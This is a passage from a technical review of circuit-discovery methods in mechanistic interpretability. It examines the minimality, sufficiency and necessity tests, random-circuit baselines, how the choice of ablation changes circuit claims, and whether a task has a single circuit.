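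The circuits probably contain more unneeded edges than these figures show. The order of removal depends on the edges' individual effects, so the procedure can miss pairs that cancel each other out. Removing edges in a different order might eliminate more of them.

Removing edges from the indirect-object circuit sometimes improved its faithfulness, which Shi and colleagues link to the heads that push against the right answer. The faithfulness check therefore isn't monotonic for this circuit, meaning that for some thresholds a smaller circuit passes and a larger one that contains it fails. A greedy search can then stop too early, as in the XOR model.

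Failing the minimality test does not in itself count against the circuit hypothesis. If half of the greater-than circuit is unnecessary, the model's behaviour may depend on even fewer edges than researchers thought. But the smaller circuit is only as faithful as the original, which failed the equivalence test.

Trimming can also make localisation worse, because deleting every edge with a small effect may remove backup edges too. Some of the removable 20% may therefore be edges that the model would use if the rest of the circuit were missing.

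### The docstring contradiction

Shi and colleagues report two incompatible results for the docstring circuit. In their main table, introduction and results section, they report that it passes the minimality test, but in their appendix they state that only the induction circuit and the two compiled circuits pass. They add there that edges not significantly different from random ones are especially common in the docstring circuit, where they make up more than half of the edges. The NeurIPS version of the paper contains the same contradiction.

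The mistake in the table's caption can't explain this. If we follow the caption when reading the minimality row, the docstring circuit fails, but so do the induction and compiled circuits, which pass according to the appendix.

The results section describes the docstring circuit as minimal but adds that a small subset of its edges could be removed without affecting faithfulness, because the random edges all have effects of approximately zero. That would explain how a circuit with very weak edges could pass, but not how more than half of its edges could fail to stand out from the random ones. Some of the circuit's edges may also have no effect. The test counts only strictly larger effects as wins, so an edge with zero effect can't beat a random edge that also has zero effect. Tiny numerical differences could then determine the test's result.

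Docstring therefore passed one of the three idealised tests only if the main table is right. If the appendix is right, it passed none, and induction is the only trained circuit that passed any. Shi and colleagues released their code, so another researcher could settle the question by rerunning the test.

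## Comparing a candidate circuit with random circuits

A circuit can fail every strict test and still do the task far better than an arbitrary piece of the network. Shi and colleagues therefore add two graded tests that compare the candidate with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the candidate is more faithful to the model than random circuits are, and the partial necessity test checks whether knocking it out does more damage than knocking out random circuits.

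### What a worthless circuit scores

A circuit's faithfulness score should be compared with the scores of random circuits because we don't know in advance what a worthless circuit would score. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, reports that random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The complements of the circuits it found scored about the same, so a complement that scores 0.15 on these questions may have kept none of the ability to answer them.

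The performance of random circuits also varies between models. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies how models extract an answer from a passage in the prompt. With a random circuit, the probability of the right answer was 0.045 in Vicuna, 0.07 in Phi-3 and 0.081 in Llama-3-8B.

The spread of the random circuits' scores matters as well as their average. Suppose random circuits average 0.15. A candidate that scores 0.4 is remarkable if they almost never exceed 0.2, but not if many of them reach 0.5. The sufficiency test accounts for this spread by counting how many random circuits the candidate beats.

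### The sufficiency test

Shi and colleagues build and use the random circuits as follows:

1. Start with an empty circuit and take a random walk through the model's graph from the input to the output. Add the edges of that walk to the circuit.
2. Keep adding walks until the circuit has at least $k$ edges.
3. Measure how faithful this random circuit $C^r$ is to the model.
4. Repeat until there are 100 random circuits, and count how many are less faithful than the candidate $C^*$.

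The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats fewer than 90% of all the random circuits that this procedure could produce:

$$H_0:\quad P\big(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\big) < 0.9 .$$

Here $F$ is a distance, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Unlike in the strict tests, the candidate passes when we reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing harder.

As in the earlier example, the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits to pass at the 5% level. A candidate only a little better than the target will therefore often fail. One that beats 95% of all random circuits would pass only 44% of the time, and one that beats 98% would pass 95% of the time.

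No candidate can pass with fewer than 29 random circuits, because beating all of them would still give a p-value above 0.05. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the test to circuits found by a new search method and repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits, ten wins would give a p-value of 0.35 against the 90% target and would support only the claim that the candidate beats at least 74% of random circuits.

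### Size sets the difficulty

The researcher can make the test easier or harder by changing $k$, which sets the size of the random circuits. The test is easiest when they are the same size as the candidate. Larger random circuits include more of what the model uses for the task, and at full size each one is the whole model, which no candidate can outperform.

Well before that point, some random circuits will contain the whole candidate. Shi and colleagues expect these to be about as faithful as the candidate, so the candidate won't reliably outperform them. If a share $\eta$ of the random circuits contain the candidate, the highest reasonable target is $q^* = 1 - \eta$.

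This limit depends heavily on how many edges the candidate has. Suppose every edge has the same chance of being in a random circuit:

| Share of the model's edges in the random circuit | Chance that it contains a given 10-edge circuit | Chance that it contains a given 1,000-edge circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | practically zero |
| 80% | 11% | practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | practically zero |
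| 99% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A perfect 10-edge circuit should beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges only about 65% of the time, so it would almost certainly fail the test. A 1,000-edge circuit doesn't have this problem unless the random circuits are almost as big as the model.

### How the four trained circuits did

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all the strict tests, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits many times their size, with 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of their models' edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits' faithfulness isn't due to chance, and this seems right.

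This does not show that they are better circuits than the other two, because the docstring and induction circuits are small and come from toy models, so as random circuits grow, they contain those two much sooner. The result for the indirect-object circuit is also less surprising than it sounds. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in that circuit. If every edge were equally likely to be missing, a random circuit with 90% of the model would lack about 104 of them. The test therefore compares the candidate with incomplete copies of itself, each with many extra edges.

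Shi and colleagues also predict that if a task depends on one circuit and nothing else, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only when it contains the candidate. As random circuits grow, the probability that one is as faithful as the candidate should then rise together with the probability that it contains the candidate. They report that the two curves roughly match. The two toy models differ, however. Their docstring and induction circuits perform similarly against random circuits but have different chances of being contained in one. Shi and colleagues infer from this that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

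A mismatch between the curves can have several causes, though. The model may have another way to do the task, so random circuits could do as well as the candidate without containing it. Or the candidate may have spare edges, so a random circuit needs only the useful ones to do as well. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit are spare.

### The partial necessity test

The independence test failed a circuit if its complement kept any detectable trace of the ability. Partial necessity only requires that knocking out the candidate usually does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. With $\bar{C}$ for the complement of $C$, the null hypothesis is

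$$H_0:\quad P\big(F(M, \bar{C^*}) > F(M, \bar{C^r})\big) \le 0.9 .$$

The count and the binomial test are the same as for sufficiency, so the candidate again needs 96 wins out of 100. Shi and colleagues ran the test with random circuits of the candidate's own size, first drawing them from the complement and then from the whole model:

| Random circuits drawn from | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
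|---|---|---|---|---|
| the candidate's complement | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| the whole model | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Random circuits drawn from the candidate's complement share no edges with the candidate. If the candidate outperforms them, its edges matter more than the edges outside it, which is a minimum requirement for a circuit.

Random circuits drawn from the whole model can include some of the candidate's edges, and this can make a good circuit fail. Suppose a circuit has 20 of a model's 400 edges, and losing any one of them is as bad as losing all 20. A random set of 20 edges will include at least one of them about 64% of the time, and knocking it out will then do as much damage as knocking out the candidate. The candidate's knockout therefore does more damage in at most 36% of the comparisons, and the circuit fails even though every edge in it is essential. Overlap is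 more likely in a small model, where a circuit makes up a larger share of the edges, so the docstring circuit's failure is weak evidence against it. But if the paper's appendix is right, more than half of the docstring circuit's edges may be no more important than random ones, which would make overlap with essential edges a poor explanation for its failure.

### When removing everything does less harm

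Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger to see when knocking one out would do more damage than knocking out the candidate. For the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, even knocking out the whole model with resample ablation did less damage than knocking out the candidate. This was unexpected, since knocking out the whole model also removes the candidate. With zero ablation, the candidate's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected.

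The method of ablation matters because resampling every edge gives the model's normal output for the corrupted sentence. For the task with Mary and John, that sentence has other names, perhaps Sarah and Jamie, so the output should show little preference between Mary and John. Resampling only the circuit leaves signals about Sarah and Jamie on some edges and signals about Mary and John on the others. This combination never occurs in normal use and may push the output further from the right answer.

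Suppose the intact model scores Mary 3.5 above John. With every edge resampled, the two names score equally, so the squared distance from the intact model's score is $3.5^2$, or 12.25. With only the circuit resampled, John scores 0.5 above Mary, and the squared distance is $4^2$, or 16. The smaller knockout counts as more damaging because faithfulness measures distance from the intact model's score, and a lead for John is further from that score than a tie is.

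Shi and colleagues instead suggest that every edge of the circuit is essential, so removing any of them has a similar effect to removing them all. This could explain why larger knockouts do no more damage than smaller ones, but not why they do less. It also conflicts with their own finding that both circuits have spare edges.

They conclude that the effect of a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit, particularly with this kind of ablation, which is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset. The anomaly also weakens two of the passes in the table. The test was supposed to get harder as the random circuits grew, but it didn't for these two candidates, because the relative damage from knocking them out under resampling stayed constant. A researcher who reports the damage from a knockout should therefore also report the damage from ablating every edge, which is not necessarily the worst case.

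### What counts as a fair random circuit

A candidate circuit can easily beat random circuits of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of its own size. Because they all passed, the test can't help anyone choose between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found 85 different circuits with perfect accuracy in one tiny network, so no random circuit could be more accurate than any of them.

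Part of the reason is that a random set of edges often doesn't connect the input to the output. If we pick 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at random, the expected number of complete paths is about 0.45, so more than half the sets contain none. With 0.1% of the edges, fewer than one set in 500 contains a complete path. Under resample ablation, a set without a complete path produces the same output as an empty circuit.

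Random walks avoid this problem but produce circuits with more late edges than a uniform sample would have. If each step chooses uniformly among the outgoing edges, half of all walks in GPT-2 small pass through the last MLP, while fewer than 1% pass through any particular head in the first layer. This bias can make the random circuits harder or easier for the candidate to outperform, depending on which layers the model uses for the task.

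A more serious problem is that researchers search for the candidate but not for the random circuits they compare it with. Suppose a search tries 1,000 random circuits and keeps the most faithful one. On the same sentences, that circuit will be more faithful than about 99.9% of random circuits of its size, so it will pass the sufficiency test even if the network has no mechanism for the task. Testing the candidate on new sentences helps, and so does comparing it with much larger random circuits, which are harder to beat by luck.

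Comparing a candidate with other circuits found by the same search method can make the test fairer. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran each search method with 30 random seeds per task and cut all the circuits to the same size. The worse of two circuits found by the same method sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. Ranking the two against random circuits would not have revealed this, because both might score higher than nearly all of the random ones.

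### Searching in a network that can't do the task

Researchers can also check whether a search method finds a "circuit" in a network that has no relevant mechanism. Conmy and colleagues did this for induction, using a "reset" network whose weights they had scrambled. All the search methods they compared found more faithful circuits in the trained network, which suggests that the methods detect real structure. But two of them could partly fit the reset network too. One ranks heads by an importance score, and the other, subnetwork probing, learns which parts to keep. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

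*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be standard. The title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper calls the tests by Shi and colleagues the closest existing version of what it recommends, but it randomises the network instead of the circuit. Its procedure runs the same method on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

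$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the real network has to beat all of them to be significant at the 0.05 level, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. A single tie or loss raises the p-value to 0.095. Every randomised network goes through the full search, so the test accounts for a method's ability to find good-looking circuits in any network.

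The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. One of the paper's experiments trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of BERT, an earlier language model, did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Much of the information was presumably in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's signals down into features. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from trained and randomised networks received similar automated scores for interpretability.

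These experiments didn't test circuits, and using an untrained network as a baseline for circuits takes care. An untrained network can't compare years, so it gives almost the same output for the 1973 sentence and the 1901 sentence. Even an empty circuit closely matches that output, so a raw distance makes circuits in the untrained network look excellent. Dividing the distance by the gap between the full and the empty circuit doesn't work well either, because that gap is close to zero. A partly trained copy of the model, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a possible baseline, might work better if it has begun to learn the task.

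## How the choice of ablation changes the claim

When Shi and colleagues resampled signals in GPT-2 small, knocking out the greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, although the model, task and circuit were the same. A claim that "C is the circuit for task T" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

### Six choices

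Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define a test, so calling an ablation "zero", "mean" or "resample" does not fully specify it. The table shows what researchers chose for each when they first tested the two GPT-2 small circuits.

| Choice | What it decides | Indirect-object circuit | Greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | what counts as a part of the model | heads | heads and MLPs |
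| Component | whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer paths | nodes | paths |
| Value | what replaces the normal signal | mean | resampled |
| Token positions | where in the sentence to ablate | specific positions | all positions |
| Direction | whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it | destroy | destroy |
| Set | whether to ablate the circuit or its complement | complement | complement |

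These two tests differ in four of the six choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

The direction of patching matters even when two tests seem to measure the same thing. To test whether the greater-than circuit is sufficient, we can resample everything outside it, as Shi and colleagues do, or run the 1901 sentence and restore only the circuit's signals from the 1973 sentence. In the second test, components outside the circuit can still receive and process the restored signals, so the circuit may pass without being sufficient on its own.

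### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with one choice changed at a time:

| Change to the original test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Ablate edges instead of heads | close to 150% |
| Resample instead of taking the mean | lower |
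| Ignore the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including many that the circuit doesn't contain. Ablating edges matches their claim more closely, and under that test the circuit overshoots the model by about half. Miller and colleagues think this result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

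Keeping extra connections can also make a circuit look better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied the edges shared by circuits for copying a sequence. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the components involved, instead of only the chosen edges, raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model. So we can't correct for the difference between nodes and edges by assuming that one always gives higher scores, and we have to ablate whichever the claim is about.

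The last row of the table is surprising because the number of sentences in an average looks like a detail. Miller and colleagues needed only about four sentences to reproduce the 87%. They suspect the original average used so few by accident, because the published code divides the requested number of sentences among all the templates.

They attribute this to traces of particular names, which remain in a mean over a few sentences and push the model towards particular wrong answers. If a signal varies between sentences with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ sentences differs from the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That is half of $\sigma$ with four sentences and a tenth with 100. Resample ablation uses one sentence, so it is like a mean with $n = 1$. This would explain why resampling gives lower scores than averaging, and why averaging over more sentences gives higher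 ones.

### The comparison inputs help define the task

Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the comparison inputs, the sentences that supply the replacement signals. That information can reach the output even along edges outside the circuit. The comparison inputs therefore determine how much of the work the circuit has to do itself:

| Source of the replacement signals | What remains outside the circuit | What the circuit must do |
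|---|---|---|
| The same kind of sentence with other names | a name comes next, and one name occurs twice | pick out which name |
| Sentences with three different names | a name comes next | notice the repetition and pick the other name |
| Ordinary web text | general features of text | also work out that a name comes next |
| Zeros | nothing | all of this, plus supply any constant signals the model relies on |

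All four rows use the same test sentences, and a researcher could describe any of them as finding the circuit for indirect objects. Miller and colleagues first described the difference as a choice between zero ablation, where the circuit includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation, where it doesn't. A reader of their online summary objected that a mean over web text should work as well as zeros, so "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

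The clearest case is Tracr-P, the compiled model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. An attention head in its second layer uses one edge from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so the edge looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but it is essential under zero ablation, which removes it.

Conmy and colleagues treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, but the three search methods they tested used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling, and changed two of the methods to work with edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Part of the methods' apparent failure came from searching with one kind of ablation and checking the results against a circuit defined by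 another.

### Adding the wrong information

An ablation can also insert information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes the information a component carries about the input, from spoofing. A replacement signal spoofs if it makes the model treat the input as a different one, or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

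Pythia 2.8B has a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the new signals carried information about the wrong sport. The circuit also scored zero when they resampled everything outside it. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact. But it shows that a score of zero can mean "no information" under one ablation and "the wrong information" under another.

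Li and Janson argue that measuring a component's importance has one right ablation. The question, as they put it, is how well the model could possibly do without the component. Their answer is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M_a$ is the model with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far its predictions are from the normal ones. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. If mean ablation does more, the excess must come from spoofing, because the best constant gives away no more about the input than the mean does.

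In GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, ablating the median component with the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling unrelated sentences of the same kind, and 11% as much as zeros. It did 89% as much damage as using a matching sentence with only the names changed. The similarity in that last comparison supports the use of symmetric token replacement, which also changes only the key tokens, though Li and Janson found a much bigger difference when they ablated everything outside a circuit.

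Their method reduces the number of arbitrary choices, but the optimal constant still depends on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If every sentence in $\mathcal{D}$ calls for a name next, the constant can carry that information, just as a mean can. Choosing constants to minimise damage also makes preservation easier to show, because it helps the circuit match the model when we ablate the complement, but it makes localisation harder to show, because it helps the rest of the model perform the task when we ablate the circuit.

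### Newer models

Resampling gave lower scores than averaging for the indirect-object circuit, but it doesn't always do so. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation to find and test circuits in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with one to three billion parameters. With mean ablation instead, the accuracy of docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B dropped to 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that remained accurate after such changes usually kept most of the model's edges. We would expect this if the effect of the change grows with the number of ablated edges, and it is a difficulty for the circuit hypothesis, which is about small circuits.

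The choice of ablation can also determine whether a study finds an effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether models copy rare and common tokens with different circuits. Under resampling, edges found for only one frequency group improved accuracy on that group by about 0.02 to 0.03 more than on the others. Under zero ablation, this advantage fell to at most 0.012, and the paper concludes that resampling had produced the advantage.

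That conclusion is too strong. In the three largest models, zero ablation left accuracy so low that these edges improved it by less than 0.005 for any group, which is too little for a difference to show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than under resampling but not statistically significant.

Some findings hold when the ablation changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. The paper mainly tests whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit. Changing the ablation can leave this comparison intact if it shifts both results in the same direction.

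### Thousands of defensible combinations

The ablation is only one of the settings a researcher has to choose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion. Its motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

Mahale preregistered the plan and ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The settings were the search objective, ablation, corrupted sentences, metric, threshold, prompts and random seed. Only 7,561 combinations gave a circuit, because the others never met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do the task and how widely the work is spread.

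The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and is distributed. The second most common, from 28%, was that it is in the late layers and is sparse. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their combined edges.

Differences in size account for much of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%. From Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, which limits their overlap to 4% even if the larger contains the smaller. Holding different things fixed shows how important size is:

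| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, using random circuits instead | 42.3% |

Discovered circuits of up to 200 edges were more stable than random circuits of the same size, so the searches do find something. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits were less stable than the random ones. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch almost every component, so they all produce the same statement.

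Some of these circuits wouldn't count as circuits by the standards of preservation. A third of them had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Sufficiency usually measures how well a circuit performs alone, while comprehensiveness measures how much performance drops when it is removed. Almost all candidates passed the comprehensiveness threshold, so it supplied 52% of the circuits, while 78% of the candidates for sufficiency failed theirs. Part of the 73.2% may therefore reflect a mixture of circuits chosen for preservation and circuits chosen for localisation.

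The study is a single-author preprint that covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Artefact or parameter?

There are two ways to interpret this sensitivity. On the artefact reading, circuits mostly reflect the researcher's method, and a result that changes with the ablation is not a fact about the model. On the parameter reading, researchers use each ablation to test something different about the same model, so the results can differ without contradicting each other. Miller and colleagues lean towards the parameter reading when they say that the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

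The compiled model shows that sensitivity to the ablation isn't enough to establish the artefact reading. Its mechanism is definite and known, but no circuit is ideal under both ablations. A circuit with the position edge isn't minimal under resampling, and one without it doesn't preserve the behaviour under zero ablation. In symbols, the two claims

$$\exists\, C\;\, \forall A:\ \mathrm{Ideal}(C, A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall A\;\, \exists\, C:\ \mathrm{Ideal}(C, A)$$

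are different. The claim on the left says that one circuit is ideal under every ablation $A$ considered, and it is false for this model. The claim on the right allows a different circuit for each ablation, and it can still be true.

To tell the two readings apart, we should fix everything that defines the question, including the ablation, and vary only what shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a search visits the heads. If the circuits still differ widely, the ablation can't be the cause. We should also check whether we can predict the effects of changing the ablation from what each ablation deletes, as we can for the position edge.

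The results of the first check are discouraging. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran Conmy and colleagues' automated search repeatedly with the same ablation and threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer, and got substantially different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled the sentences used in the search and found that the resulting circuits overlapped by only 56% on average across three models and three tasks.

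One comparison in that paper is especially telling. On greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search with patched signals from corrupted sentences gave a circuit of 16 edges, and the same search with mean ablation gave 28. Their published overlap of 0.571 is exactly 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain the smaller one. Keeping the patched signals but combining the scores of individual sentences by their median instead of their sum gave 10 edges, of which at most three were in either of the other two circuits. In this case, a change in how the search summarised its data mattered more than a change of ablation. (One could argue that a median asks about the typical sentence, which is a slightly different question too.)

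The parameter reading is therefore right about what a circuit claim means, but it doesn't explain all the observed variation. Some of that variation comes from unstable searches, and some may arise because several circuits do the task equally well under the same ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* separates these two causes. More data or a better search could reduce the instability, but neither would make a circuit unique.

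### A fully specified claim

A claim that carries its ablation as a parameter might read as follows. The thresholds are only examples:

> In GPT-2 small, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and separate edges for queries, keys and values, the listed edges preserve performance on the greater-than task for sentences from the published template. To test this, we run the model on each sentence and, for each edge outside the list, replace its signal at every token position with the one from a copy of the sentence whose start year ends in 01. The score is the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. On more than 90% of sentences from the template, the circuit's score is within 0.1 of the full model's. We will accept this claim at 95% confidence if the scores are that close on at least 96 of 100 randomly drawn sentences not used in the search for the circuit.

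The central condition is

$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big(\big|\,s(C_A(x), y) - s(M(x), y)\,\big| < 0.1\Big) > 0.9,$$

where $C_A$ is the circuit run under ablation $A$, which covers all six choices. The claim should also come with the list of edges and their number.

This is a claim about preservation only, so localisation and minimality would each need a similar claim of their own.

Replacing 01 with 50 tests a different claim. The signals outside the circuit will then favour years after 50 instead of almost all years, so the same edges may pass one test and fail the other. To make a claim that doesn't depend on this choice, a researcher has to test a range of replacement years and require the circuit to pass for all of them. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees for small vision models similarly cover a continuous range of patched values.

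## Whether a task has a single circuit

Even a fully specified claim may be true of more than one list of edges. Researchers write about "the" indirect-object circuit as if each task had exactly one, but the model may use different mechanisms for different inputs to the same task, or many different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed pairs of tasks to see what a circuit search would return. In one dataset, half of the prompts are additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half test entity binding, which means remembering which object is in which box. The team searched for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each circuit on new examples of both tasks:

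| Data used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit from the mixed data matches the specialised circuit on addition and does slightly better than the specialised circuit on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% belong to both specialised circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. It looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

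These figures also suggest that the addition circuit had many spare edges. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit, but it scores just as well.

The tests for an ideal circuit wouldn't reveal that a circuit combines two separate ones. Suppose a dataset mixes two tasks equally, each task has an ideal circuit, and neither circuit disturbs the other. Together, the two circuits preserve the model's behaviour on the mixed dataset, and removing them destroys it. Every edge also matters, because removing any one changes the score on at least half of the examples. Any dataset with a score counts as a task, so the circuit hypothesis is true of the mixed task, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has a single way of doing it.

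Combining mechanisms takes more edges. If a task covered 40 mechanisms that each needed a separate 1% of the model, a circuit for the whole task would need 40% of it. That could easily exceed the size limit $k$, and the hypothesis would be false for the task as a whole, even though every example depends on a small circuit.

### Variants of one task

No one would mistake addition and entity binding for one task, but a task that looks uniform could hide the same problem. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the subject matter. In the task with Mary and John, for example, they added a third person or replaced the names with single letters. They then measured how much worse the circuit from variant $i$ does on variant $j$ than $j$'s own circuit:

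$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is the test data for variant $j$. A transfer fails if this loss is larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test examples. They tested 136 pairs across three models:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
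| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred both ways, so changing the prompts doesn't always produce a different circuit.

The seven pairs that transferred neither way are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfers are harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1, a circuit found on additions with three numbers also worked for two numbers, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. The model may use the same mechanism for both and need something extra for the third number. But some one-way losses were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions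 about the eighth.

The allowance for random variation covers the choice of test examples but not the search. A search on a fresh sample of the same variant can return a noticeably different circuit, so unstable searches may cause some of the failures. Rai and colleagues could check this by measuring how well circuits transfer between two samples of the same variant.

### Grouping the examples first

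Most search methods score every edge on each example and then average the scores, which merges any separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples first, then finding a circuit for each group with an ordinary method.

To form the groups, they record which edges account for 99% of the estimated importance on each example, compress each record to 20 numbers, and cluster similar examples. On a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences in GPT-2, they got seven clusters, each with examples from only one task. The method also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of those pairs, compared with two when the groups were random.

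For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method therefore works best where the mechanisms differ most. It also requires choosing the number of clusters. When clustering within a single task, Rai and colleagues supplied the true number of variants because their automatic rule split the data into too many clusters.

A cluster of examples may not correspond to a single mechanism. The seven clusters in GPT-2 came from only two tasks with three variants each, and two of the clusters consisted of indirect-object sentences that used letters as names. Rai and colleagues treat clusters as hypotheses to test and leave open how to assign new examples to them. Researchers also need a rule for when to stop splitting clusters. If every example has its own cluster, no cluster can mix mechanisms, but the circuits no longer explain anything general about the task.

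### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Grouping can't help if many circuits fit the same examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied this in networks small enough to check every circuit. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR. Each of the 85 circuits mentioned earlier gives the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. The paper then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

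A neuron can have more than one interpretation because its output is a continuous number, while a logic gate's output is 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron takes two binary inputs and outputs 0.1 when neither is 1, 0.5 when exactly one is, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat outputs above 0.3 as 1, and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7 instead. The rest of the circuit may exclude one of these interpretations, but often it doesn't.

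Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to give a single answer. The paper tested two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and found both in the network, with 159 different mappings between the algorithms' steps and the neurons. All of the mappings passed the kind of intervention test used in causal abstraction. In a broader experiment, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

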